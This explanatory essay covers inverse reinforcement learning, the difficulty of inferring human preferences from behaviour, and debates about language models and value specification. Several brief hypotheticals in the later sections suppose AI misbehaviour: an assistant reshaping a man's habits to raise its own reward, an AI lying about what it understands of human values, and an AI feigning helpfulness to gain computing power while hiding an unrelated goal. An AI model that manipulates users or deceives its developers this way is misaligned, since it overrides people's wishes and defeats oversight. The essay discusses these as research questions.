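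The doughnut walker fails the first condition, because he usually goes in when he reaches the door. He would pass it if he went in only one day in ten. To tell whether noisy rationality is a safe assumption, an observer therefore needs to know whether the person's usual behaviour is good for them, which is close to what the observer was trying to find out.

Skalse and Abate's 2024 follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, shows that even a mild error in the assumed planner can produce a large error in the inferred reward. In another paper that year, they found that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically or in other non-standard ways generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards for an observer to identify the best policy, even if the observer models their discounting correctly.

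### What more environments can settle

Even an observer who knew the right planner would find several reward functions that fit the walker's behavior. Some of the differences between them don't matter. For example, doubling all of the walker's rewards, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change which action is best for him.

Other differences do matter. Suppose that $\beta = 0.9$, and that a man gets a thrill of 5 from standing at the shop door, whatever he does there, but finds the step that takes him there unpleasant, at −4.5. The thrill comes one step later, so when he takes that step it is worth $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ to him. This cancels the unpleasantness, so he behaves exactly like a man who feels neither.

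Kang sets out the general rule, which Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar established for economic models in 2002. If people are noisily rational and the observer knows $\beta$ and what each action leads to, two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ produce the same behaviour exactly when

$$r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a) = \Phi(s) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a]$$

for some function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number. Here $s'$ is the state that follows. In the example, $\Phi$ is 5 at the door and 0 everywhere else. However long the record, it can't distinguish between reward functions related in this way.

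An observer could tell the two men apart by watching them before and after a change to the street. Suppose roadworks mean that the step towards the shop now leads to the door only half the time. The man with the thrill still loses 4.5 by taking the step, but can expect only $0.9 \times 0.5 \times 5 = 2.25$ in return. This makes him less willing to take it, for a reason that doesn't apply to the man without the thrill.

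This is also why a reward function that fits today's behaviour can fail after a change. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) points out that a model may reproduce the routes drivers take now without predicting what they would do after a new toll or a road closure.

Armstrong and Mindermann treat uncertainty about a person's rationality as a further kind of ambiguity, and a worse one, because watching the person in more environments may not remove it. For example, the impatient walker can behave the same way as a man who plans flawlessly but hates to refuse a doughnut. Refusing one loses this man 13.3 points, two-thirds of what he would lose from the sickness. At the door, going in is worth −10 to him and walking past is worth −13.3, so he goes in. The difference of 3.3 is the same as for the impatient man, so with the same amount of noise they go in equally often.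 Given the choice a few steps earlier, both prefer a side street that loses them only half a point.

An observer can't tell the two men apart by selling them other doughnuts. If a doughnut gives pleasure $x$ and later sickness $y$, going in beats walking past by $x - y/3$ for both men. Changing the delay before the sickness would separate them, but someone could then say that how bad refusing is also depends on the delay, and the two accounts would again predict the same behaviour. Some account of this kind always exists, because it has been proved that any reward function fits any behaviour. Like the short-sighted man and the embarrassed man with their umbrellas, the two need different help. Pulling them past the door would leave the impatient man better off by 10 and the other man worse off by 3.3.

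### When the observer already knows one payoff

Collecting data in a second environment is often impossible, so economists usually fix the reward function by assuming they know the reward of one action in every state. In John Rust's study of when a bus company replaces its engines, the known action is replacing the engine, and its reward comes from the price of a new one. Kang shows how to derive the rest of the reward function. Let $a_s$ be the known action in state $s$, with a reward of 0, and take $\sigma = 1$.

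1. The frequencies of two actions in the same state give the difference in their long-run value, since $Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_s) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$.
2. The value $V(s)$ of being in each state is the only solution of $V(s) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a_s] - \log \pi(a_s \mid s)$, which contains no unknown rewards.
3. Together these give $Q$ for every action. Subtracting the value of what comes next leaves the immediate reward, $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$.

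Kang calls the assumption a normalisation and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because if the assumed payoff is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Both descriptions are fair, but the second matters more to anyone who plans to act on the result. If an observer assumes that walking past the shop is worth 0, a doughnut appears to be worth 3.3 to the man who hates refusing, when it is actually worth −10 to him.

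Rawat and Rust also give an extreme example of how little a perfect fit proves. An observer can always set the reward for each action $a$ to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of how often the person takes that action in state $s$. A noisily rational person with these rewards would behave exactly as the real person does. This is a noisy version of the degenerate pair in which people want to do whatever they do.

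The assumption is safest when circumstances determine the payoff. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of people who read fiction in paid instalments. A reader can always stop, and the researchers assumed that stopping has a payoff of zero, both then and later. This let them separate how much readers enjoyed an episode from how much they looked forward to the next one. They found that giving keen readers free access to the weaker episodes could increase those readers' later purchases.

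Another approach, adversarial IRL, tries to separate the real part of a person's apparent reward from the $\Phi$ term. This would be valuable because the real part carries over to new conditions. In one test that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A robot using a policy learned by imitation failed completely, while one trained on the separated reward found a new way to crawl.

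Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed only under strict conditions. The reward must depend on the state, not the action. Every action must have one certain outcome, the possible moves must connect the states closely enough, and training must reach its ideal end point exactly. If any of these conditions fails, the ambiguity can return.

### Mistaken beliefs

The walker might also go in because he is wrong about how doughnuts will affect him. Suppose he is perfectly patient but thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance of feeling sick. He expects a net value of $10 - 0.3 \times 20 = +4$, so he goes in. A friend could help him by telling him the facts, but that wouldn't help the impatient man, who already knows them.

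Rawat and Rust explain that because behaviour alone doesn't separate beliefs from rewards, researchers usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what follows from their actions are correct. Methods that don't model those consequences still rely on this assumption, because they use what actually happened after each action as if the person had expected it.

Researchers can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs, as Anderson and colleagues did in 2025 with professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win the game, so they set the reward to 1 for winning it and 0 for losing it. They then used where players aimed their serves to infer how likely each player thought each serve was to succeed. They attribute the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

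That works because few people doubt what a tennis player wants during a match. There is no such agreement about what someone walking home wants. An observer who assumed that the walker wanted above all to be healthy would conclude that he had strange beliefs about doughnuts.

Hidden beliefs make an agent's choices hard to predict even when we know what it wants and how well it reasons. The medical AI that Bellot and colleagues describe could in principle estimate the second treatment's advantage at anywhere between −1 and +1. Its behaviour so far narrows this only to between −0.4 and +0.8, so it could still favour either treatment.

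The condition for ruling out a choice depends partly on how common the new circumstances were in the old data. If most of the earlier patients already had the blood pressure that the new drug produces, the AI's record would be a better guide. Similarly, an observer who has often seen the walker on streets with a bakery can say more about what he will do at a doughnut shop than one who has seen him only in the park.

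### Acting while the question is open

Someone may have to help the walker before anyone knows which reward function is right. Lazzati and Metelli write that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and act as if it were the true one. These methods also give no estimate of how much the choice could cost. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the action $x$ whose worst possible loss is smallest:

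$$x \in \arg\min_{x'} \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathcal{L}(r, x')$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that fit the evidence, and $\mathcal{L}(r,x')$ is the person's loss from $x'$ if $r$ is the true reward function. The lowest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve measures how far the evidence falls short of what the task requires.

Suppose an assistant plans the walker's route home and assumes that a doughnut is worth either +3.3 or −10 to him.

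| What the assistant does | Loss if +3.3 is right | Loss if −10 is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes him to the shop | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Always steers him away | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Takes him at random, one day in four | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The rule selects the last row because it considers only the worst case. This looks odd, since it means sometimes giving a man a doughnut that may well make him ill to guard against the smaller risk of depriving him. An assistant who thought the two possibilities equally likely would steer him away every time, for an average loss of 1.7. Lazzati and Metelli chose the worst case because their setting provides no probabilities for the reward functions. A simplicity prior would supply some, but only by favouring whichever pair was shorter.

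The rule's guarantee also depends on the choice of the set $\mathcal{R}$. One version assumes that the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by no more than a fixed amount. The walker loses 10 by going in, so if the observer allows for a shortfall of at most 5, the set leaves out his true reward function and the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the observer allows for any planner, the set contains every reward function and the rule can guarantee very little.

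### Changing the walker

An assistant that can influence the walker can also deal with its uncertainty by changing his behaviour. Suppose it gives equal weight to the values +3.3 and −10. A doughnut is then worth $0.5 \times 3.3 - 0.5 \times 10 = -3.3$ on average, so the assistant keeps him on the side street and scores 0. But if its score depends on whatever reward function his later behaviour seems to support, it could hand him free samples every evening until he has a habit and sets out for the shop on purpose.

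After that, even an observer who allowed for impatience would wrongly conclude that the walker wants doughnuts. The evidence that he didn't was that he tried to avoid the shop from a distance, and he no longer does. The assistant would score +3.3 for each doughnut it brought him, although each one is worth −10 under his original reward function, so it would have gained by changing the man rather than by finding out what he wanted.

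Armstrong and Mindermann use planners and rewards to define this kind of interference in an appendix to their paper. An AI manipulates or overrides someone's preferences when it pushes them towards situations in which their policy is very bad by their own reward function. The impatient walker's regret is zero on the side street but 10 at the shop door, because he goes in when he should walk past. An assistant that leads him to the door is therefore overriding his preferences.

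The definition gives a different answer if the walker wanted doughnuts from the start. His regret at the door is then zero, and the free samples only introduced him to something he likes. To apply the test, the assistant has to know whether he wanted doughnuts at the start, and his behaviour no longer shows this once he has the habit.

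## A poker player's call and the assumptions that behaviour does not supply

The doughnut walker's behaviour was recorded over many evenings. In another appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a single choice in a game of poker. Alice can call, by matching Bob's bet and comparing cards, or fold, by giving up the hand. Each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the tens of clubs and spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds the kings of clubs and hearts, which gives her three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens.

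Only one of the 990 pairs of cards Bob could be holding is the pair of tens. Alice calls, even though he has been playing this hand very confidently, which suggests that his cards are strong.

The obvious explanation for Alice's call is that she wants the money and thinks, going by the cards, that she will win. She may instead want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. If she is also going by his manner, she calls because she expects to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, because Bob loses whatever Alice wins.

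Suppose that, compared with folding, calling gains Alice 100 if her hand is better and loses her 100 if it isn't (the stakes are invented). Suppose also that Bob's manner suggests she has a 20 per cent chance of winning.

| What Alice wants | Going by the cards (99.9% chance of winning) | Going by Bob's manner (20% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | +99.8, so she calls | −60, so she folds |
| Bob to win | −99.8, so she folds | +60, so she calls |

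Her call rules out two of the four combinations, but she is playing for money in one of the remaining two and playing to lose in the other.

An observer who assumes that Alice weighs evidence correctly can go further and conclude that she wants the money. The odds against Bob holding the tens start at 989 to 1, so his manner would have to be 989 times as likely with the tens as without them before she should think he had an even chance of holding them. Hardly anyone's manner is that revealing. But plenty of people trust their reading of a face too much, and the call doesn't show whether Alice is one of them.

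### Watching her for longer

In *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Armstrong, who credits the example to Xavier O'Rourke, doubts that watching Alice for the rest of the evening would show whether she wants Bob or money, though most people would expect it to. If she wants Bob, she may still have played hard for money earlier, because he would enjoy beating a strong opponent more. If she wants money, she may still flirt with him as a consolation prize. If she could also raise the bet, an observer would have more evidence but also more possible explanations, such as a plan to trick Bob into folding.

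In a later post, *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong accepts that in practice we could usually tell whether Alice wants the money or Bob, from how she responds when Bob flirts, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. He argues that we can use these clues only because we already assume a great deal about people. Suppose she sees that Bob's cards are worthless and calls. We conclude that she wants the money, because she would have folded if she wanted Bob to win. But we are assuming that she is competent enough to lose on purpose. An agent could want Bob and still act in every situation exactly as a money-lover would, though Armstrong argues that we would not recognise such an agent as human.

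### Two programs that make the same call

Armstrong and Mindermann then imagine that the observer can read the program Alice is running. They give two short programs, which in slightly simplified form are:

```
Program I
chance = card_estimate(Alice's cards, shared cards)
if chance > 0.5: call
otherwise: fold

Program II
chance = player_estimate(Bob's behaviour)
if chance < 0.5: call
otherwise: fold
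```

On the figures above, the first program calculates a chance of 0.999 and the second a chance of 0.2, and both call. The first calls when Alice will probably win, so she is playing for money. The second calls when she will probably lose, so she wants Bob. (In a real game the cut-off for a money-lover would be below 0.5, because the winner also takes what is already in the pot.)

The proof that any reward function fits any behaviour uses only what an agent does, so it doesn't apply when an observer can also read the agent's program. Reading the program of the three-button machine H didn't help, because H only switches buttons and calculates nothing about its situation. Alice's program gives an observer more to interpret, because it estimates her chance of winning and compares the estimate with a threshold.

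However, the observer is relying on the names in the code. Program II would run the same way if the programmer had called the number $x$, and the observer could then tell from the code only that $x$ is low when Bob looks confident. Suppose Alice thinks Bob is a habitual bluffer and $x$ is her estimate of *his* chance of winning. Every instruction and calculated value stays the same, but she now calls when she thinks Bob will probably lose, so she is playing for money.

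*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* examines this difficulty with a more general program that averages two estimates:

$$P = a\,h_1(\text{Alice's cards, shared cards}) + (1-a)\,h_2(\text{Bob's behaviour})$$

Here $a$ is the weight Alice gives to the cards. With estimates of 0.999 and 0.2, a program that calls when $P$ is above 0.5 will call if $a$ is greater than about 0.38, and one that calls when $P$ is below 0.5 will call if $a$ is smaller than that. $h_1$ has a fairly clear meaning, because it rises as Alice's cards improve compared with a random hand. But $h_2$ depends only on how Bob behaves, and it could stand for several things.

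Watching $h_2$ change would help show what it represents. Suppose Bob looks confident, shows his cards, and turns out to have a strong hand. The next time he looks like that, $h_2$ should be lower if it is Alice's estimate of her own chance of winning, and higher if it is her estimate of Bob's. Armstrong would also be more willing to treat $h_2$ as an estimate of her chances if it rose when her cards were better.

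It is harder to tell what an agent wants when it learns badly. In the word game Codenames, Bob says "Aquatic" to point Alice towards the word "Dolphin". She uses her internal map of how Bob connects words, picks "New York", and then updates the map in the wrong direction. From this alone, we might say that she is trying to lose, but if the map is part of a larger model that she uses whenever she sees or thinks about Bob, it makes more sense to say that she is trying and failing to understand him.

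### From variable names to brains

**Symbol grounding** is the problem of connecting a symbol inside a system with what it stands for. *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* treats it as the practical question of how well a particular internal variable tracks a particular thing in the world. On this approach, the philosopher John Searle's denial that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature amounts to claiming that the thermostat's internal variables track temperature poorly.

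A brain has no variable names to read, but the labels needed to interpret it may be short. Armstrong (2020), in *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, imagines a detailed encyclopaedia written in Linear A, an undeciphered script from ancient Crete. A short text in both Linear A and English would make the whole encyclopaedia useful. If the encyclopaedia were random marks, someone could still invent a key that turned them into true statements, but the key would have to contain all the information. The short bilingual text works because the encyclopaedia's writer and reader both had symbols for the same world.

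The relations between symbols also help show what the symbols mean. If "gavagai" means either a rabbit or a cooked meal, and "snark" probably means fur, then an author who nearly always uses "snark" with "gavagai" probably means a rabbit. Similarly, a pattern of activity in Alice's brain that appears whenever she looks at Bob, hears his name or plans what to say to him is probably about Bob.

Brain scans can already show, to some extent, how a brain handles particular concepts and images, but they are far from being able to read the equivalent of Program II. In the discussion below *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a critic predicted that most neuroscientists would not expect to be able to do this within ten years. Armstrong conceded that much of what he hoped for from neuroscience was still close to science fiction.

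Even with perfect labels, someone would still have to decide which preferences to attribute to the person. Armstrong proposes looking for the small models that people form of a situation and the outcomes they mark in them as better or worse. He acknowledges that treating these marks as the person's real preferences is a **normative assumption**, an assumption about what counts as a want or a mistake that observation alone can't supply. His critic pointed out that Alice's brain probably contains a model of Bob, including what he wants. Someone reading her brain would find a strong wish for Bob to win the hand, even if that wish was only part of her model of him.

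### The sense people have of one another

The other players would form views of Alice without examining her brain, and these would probably be similar. Armstrong's *preferences as an instinctive stance* attributes this to "empathy machinery" that evolution gave people for modelling other humans. He suspects that our goals and our expectations of how people with goals will behave evolved together. That would explain why working out what someone wants seems to help so much in predicting their behaviour, even though the two tasks are separate according to the proof.

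The machinery can make a complicated explanation feel simple. When people applied it to the weather, they concluded that gods were responsible. "Thor is angry" is a simple explanation of lightning for someone who already has a human sense of anger, but for an observer without one, it is far more complex than electromagnetism. Armstrong thinks an AI without this machinery would likewise find "people are fully rational" a simpler account of human behaviour than the one we use.

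In an exchange about *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, the example was an alien that sees opportunities for profit everywhere and watches people ignore them. It might infer that people don't want to be rich. One participant suggested pointing out an opportunity to someone. If they took it, they probably hadn't noticed it before. But the participant admitted that it could be very hard to establish what someone has noticed, since they might have seen the opportunity long ago, taken a better one and forgotten the first.

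Armstrong calls the problem of learning what people want "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He proposes to find the assumptions people already use to interpret one another and give those to the AI. The AI could then work out what any person wanted, whereas learning Alice's wants directly would reveal nothing about Bob's. His critic answered that a person's method of inferring wants is as hard to identify from the outside as the wants themselves. Armstrong agreed that it was no easier, but he didn't think either task was insoluble. His proposal still has the advantage that much of the work has to be done only once.

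A second objection is harder to answer, because people misjudge one another. Players who came for the money will tend to assume that Alice did too. If she came for Bob, an AI that copied their judgement would copy their mistake. The critic wanted an AI to aim at what people would conclude with plenty of time and information, and rejected any design that took their current view of someone as final. Armstrong hoped to handle this by including people's wishes about their own wishes, such as a wish to become less selfish.

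A reader called Veedrac thought Armstrong conceded too much by treating preferences as interpretations. Veedrac argued that the existence of many possible reward functions for Alice doesn't show that her preferences are subjective. We can also measure temperature on a scale where bigger numbers mean hotter or on one where they mean colder, and that doesn't make heat subjective. Armstrong replied that an outside observer would find no specific set of preferences in us, and that it was enough for us to define them with our own empathy and self-reflection.

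Veedrac is right that having many possible scales doesn't make the thing measured unreal. But a person building an assistant still has to choose a scale. Veedrac also suggests that we know which mental states are good and which are bad. This only partly helps, because Alice might enjoy beating Bob and still have wanted to lose.

### What Alice says about herself

The simplest assumption about people's statements is that their expressions of regret are accurate. *Normative assumptions* starts from this and raises the question of why an AI shouldn't use other statements as well. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* describes the brief judgements people constantly make, such as "he's being silly" or "I'm irrational around them", each of which reveals a small piece of the model the speaker is using to judge a situation.

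Regret and surprise are especially useful because they show a difference between what someone expected and what happened. Suppose Bob turns over a losing hand. Alice's face could then reveal more than her call did. If she was running Program I, she expected this and is pleased. If she was running Program II, she expected to lose, so she is surprised and sorry.

Alice could also be hiding her motives. Armstrong notes that people have strong reasons to lie about both sexual desire and poker strategy. Alice might hide her interest in Bob because admitting it could spoil her chances, and she wouldn't want the other players to know how she reads them. An AI therefore needs to know when to believe people. Armstrong would trust someone sober and relaxed confiding in an impersonal computer more than a worker with an insecure job speaking in front of the whole office. This is sensible, but he is relying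 on the same human sense of other people that the AI lacks.

Even honest people cannot always say what they want. One reader of the poker example observed that people who want two things almost equally may not know which they want more. If Alice ends up with Bob, she may decide afterwards that she had wanted him all along.

### How much information is missing?

If *Preferences and biases, the information argument* is right that a person's full policy contains too little information to determine both their biases and their preferences, the missing information has to come from normative assumptions.

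Alice's policy includes everything she would say about the hand, but it doesn't determine which of her statements to believe. She might say "I wanted the pot" at the table and tell a friend "I wanted Bob" the next morning, and an observer needs a rule for choosing between them.

That rule could be short, in which case little information is missing. Suppose a reasonable account of Alice has to label 1,000 of her acts as mistakes or not, and she would label 980 of them correctly if asked in private when sober. Labelling every act separately takes up to 1,000 bits. A rule to believe her private answers might take 100 bits, and identifying the 20 exceptions would take about 10 bits each, for a total of 300. These figures are invented, and the saving would disappear if her private answers were mostly wrong. The information argument by itself doesn't determine whether the gap is 300 bits or 300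 million.

Armstrong also hopes for a short rule. If an AI already understood human concepts, he writes, it might be enough to tell it to look through a collection of psychology research and "take it as roughly true". That instruction would cover thousands of findings about when people misremember, misjudge risks or give in to temptation. A reader asked whether Armstrong, as an intelligence that understands human concepts, would himself arrive at the right assumptions this way. He said no, but he expected the result to be much closer than other approaches would get, and thought someone might be able to refine it.

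He was right to be cautious, because some findings turn out to be wrong or hold only in certain conditions, as the later work on anchoring and real purchases suggests. Psychologists also have to decide what a rational person would do before they can call anything a bias, and participants in the experiments on the Allais paradox disagreed about that. An AI that treated the research as roughly true would adopt those decisions along with the data. The research might show how far people generally overestimate their ability to read faces, but not whether Alice wants Bob.

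### Judgements learned from text

Armstrong's shortcut needs a machine that understands human concepts, and language models now come much closer to this than anything that existed when he and Mindermann wrote their paper. Their training text includes a vast number of explanations of what people want and where they went wrong. If asked why a woman calls with three kings and two tens, a language model can suggest that she wants the money. If the story adds that she can't stop looking at Bob, the model can suggest another reason.

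This is consistent with the proof because the text contains judgements about what people want and where they err, as well as the behaviour being judged. A model trained on it can therefore learn normative assumptions that its designers never wrote down. Someone still has to decide to treat the model's answers as evidence about what people want, but they can state that decision in one sentence of English.

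In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 should change how hard people think it is to specify human values. He addresses researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Yudkowsky had written about a genie who is asked to get someone's mother away from the centre of a burning building and throws her out of it. The wish left out most of what the person cared about. Barnett thinks GPT-4 largely avoids this kind of failure because it generally does what people mean and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

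Barnett distinguishes three possibilities. An AI may understand what people value but lie about it or stay silent. It may be able to tell us, reliably and in a form we can use, which outcomes people would consider good. Or it may try to bring those outcomes about. He claims that GPT-4 was well on the way to achieving the second at a level "about as good as humans", but explicitly does not claim the third.

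According to Barnett, MIRI replies that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values, and that nobody there doubted an advanced AI would understand them. Barnett accepts that they expected this, but he quotes older work in which they also treated specifying values as difficult. In 2016, for example, Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good at language so early. Barnett seems to have the stronger case on the history, though he says himself that what people argue now matters far more.

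In 2020 Armstrong thought the symbols of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, were almost certainly ungrounded, because a program could produce human-like writing with a simple model of how people write and no full model of the world they write about. A language model's answers about what people want might similarly reflect how people write about wants rather than the wants themselves. Armstrong hoped to extract people's judgements about wants, so this is a problem mainly when the writing doesn't represent those judgements well. People may describe a stranger's mistakes more freely than their own, and they seldom record what they think of a choice ten years later.

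To measure whether a model recovers people's considered preferences, researchers would therefore have to compare its answers with what people think after time and reflection, not just with their first answers. They might ask Alice in private a month after the game, then check whether a model given only the hand and her remarks at the table had predicted her reply.

First answers already matter a great deal when developers train a reward model on people's comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran studies with human participants to test whether they could influence people to express their preferences in a way that fits a chosen model of choice, rather than looking for a model that fits people better, as is usual. Making the assumption true could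 be easier than finding a true one. But anyone who uses this method has to be sure that it changes only how people report their wants, not the wants themselves, and the reports alone can't establish that.

### Stating a want and acting on it

A common response to Barnett distinguishes a system that can state what people want from one that acts on it. False beliefs tend to cause failed predictions. An AI that reasons badly about economics will make mistakes there, and probably in other subjects, so training that improves its predictions will tend to correct its reasoning. Caring about the wrong things does not make predictions worse in this way. An AI that is indifferent to Alice can predict her next bet, or the orbit of Mars, as accurately as one that wants her to do well.

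Critics of this argument point out that people choose what to train for, so a developer can penalise an AI for treating someone badly just as easily as for a false prediction. As the AI's behaviour improves, the penalties can become more precise. An AI that has learned never to lie could then learn that it may lie to protect someone from a murderer. Training can therefore put pressure on any behaviour the developer can recognise and score. The original argument still has some force, because accurate beliefs help with almost every task, while concern for people helps only with tasks where someone has thought to reward it.

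Connecting a good set of answers to a powerful system could also go wrong. Barnett suggests, hypothetically, having a machine maximise a function that rates outcomes as well as a person does. The machine would look for the outcome with the highest rating, which may be so strange that nobody has checked whether the rating is right. In the railway example from Cross and colleagues, one wrong rating was enough to crash the trains. Ratings good enough for advising Alice on a hand of poker might not be good enough for a system that can change anything about her life.

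Suppose Alice tells an AI model that she wants the money, and it helps her win. It may care about how she does. Or it may want something unrelated, such as to calculate as many digits of π as possible, and have worked out that its developers will give it more computing power if it is helpful. It would give her the same advice in either case, at least as long as it expected that reward. Its developers can read every number inside it, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent, so the developers would have to infer what it wants from what it does.
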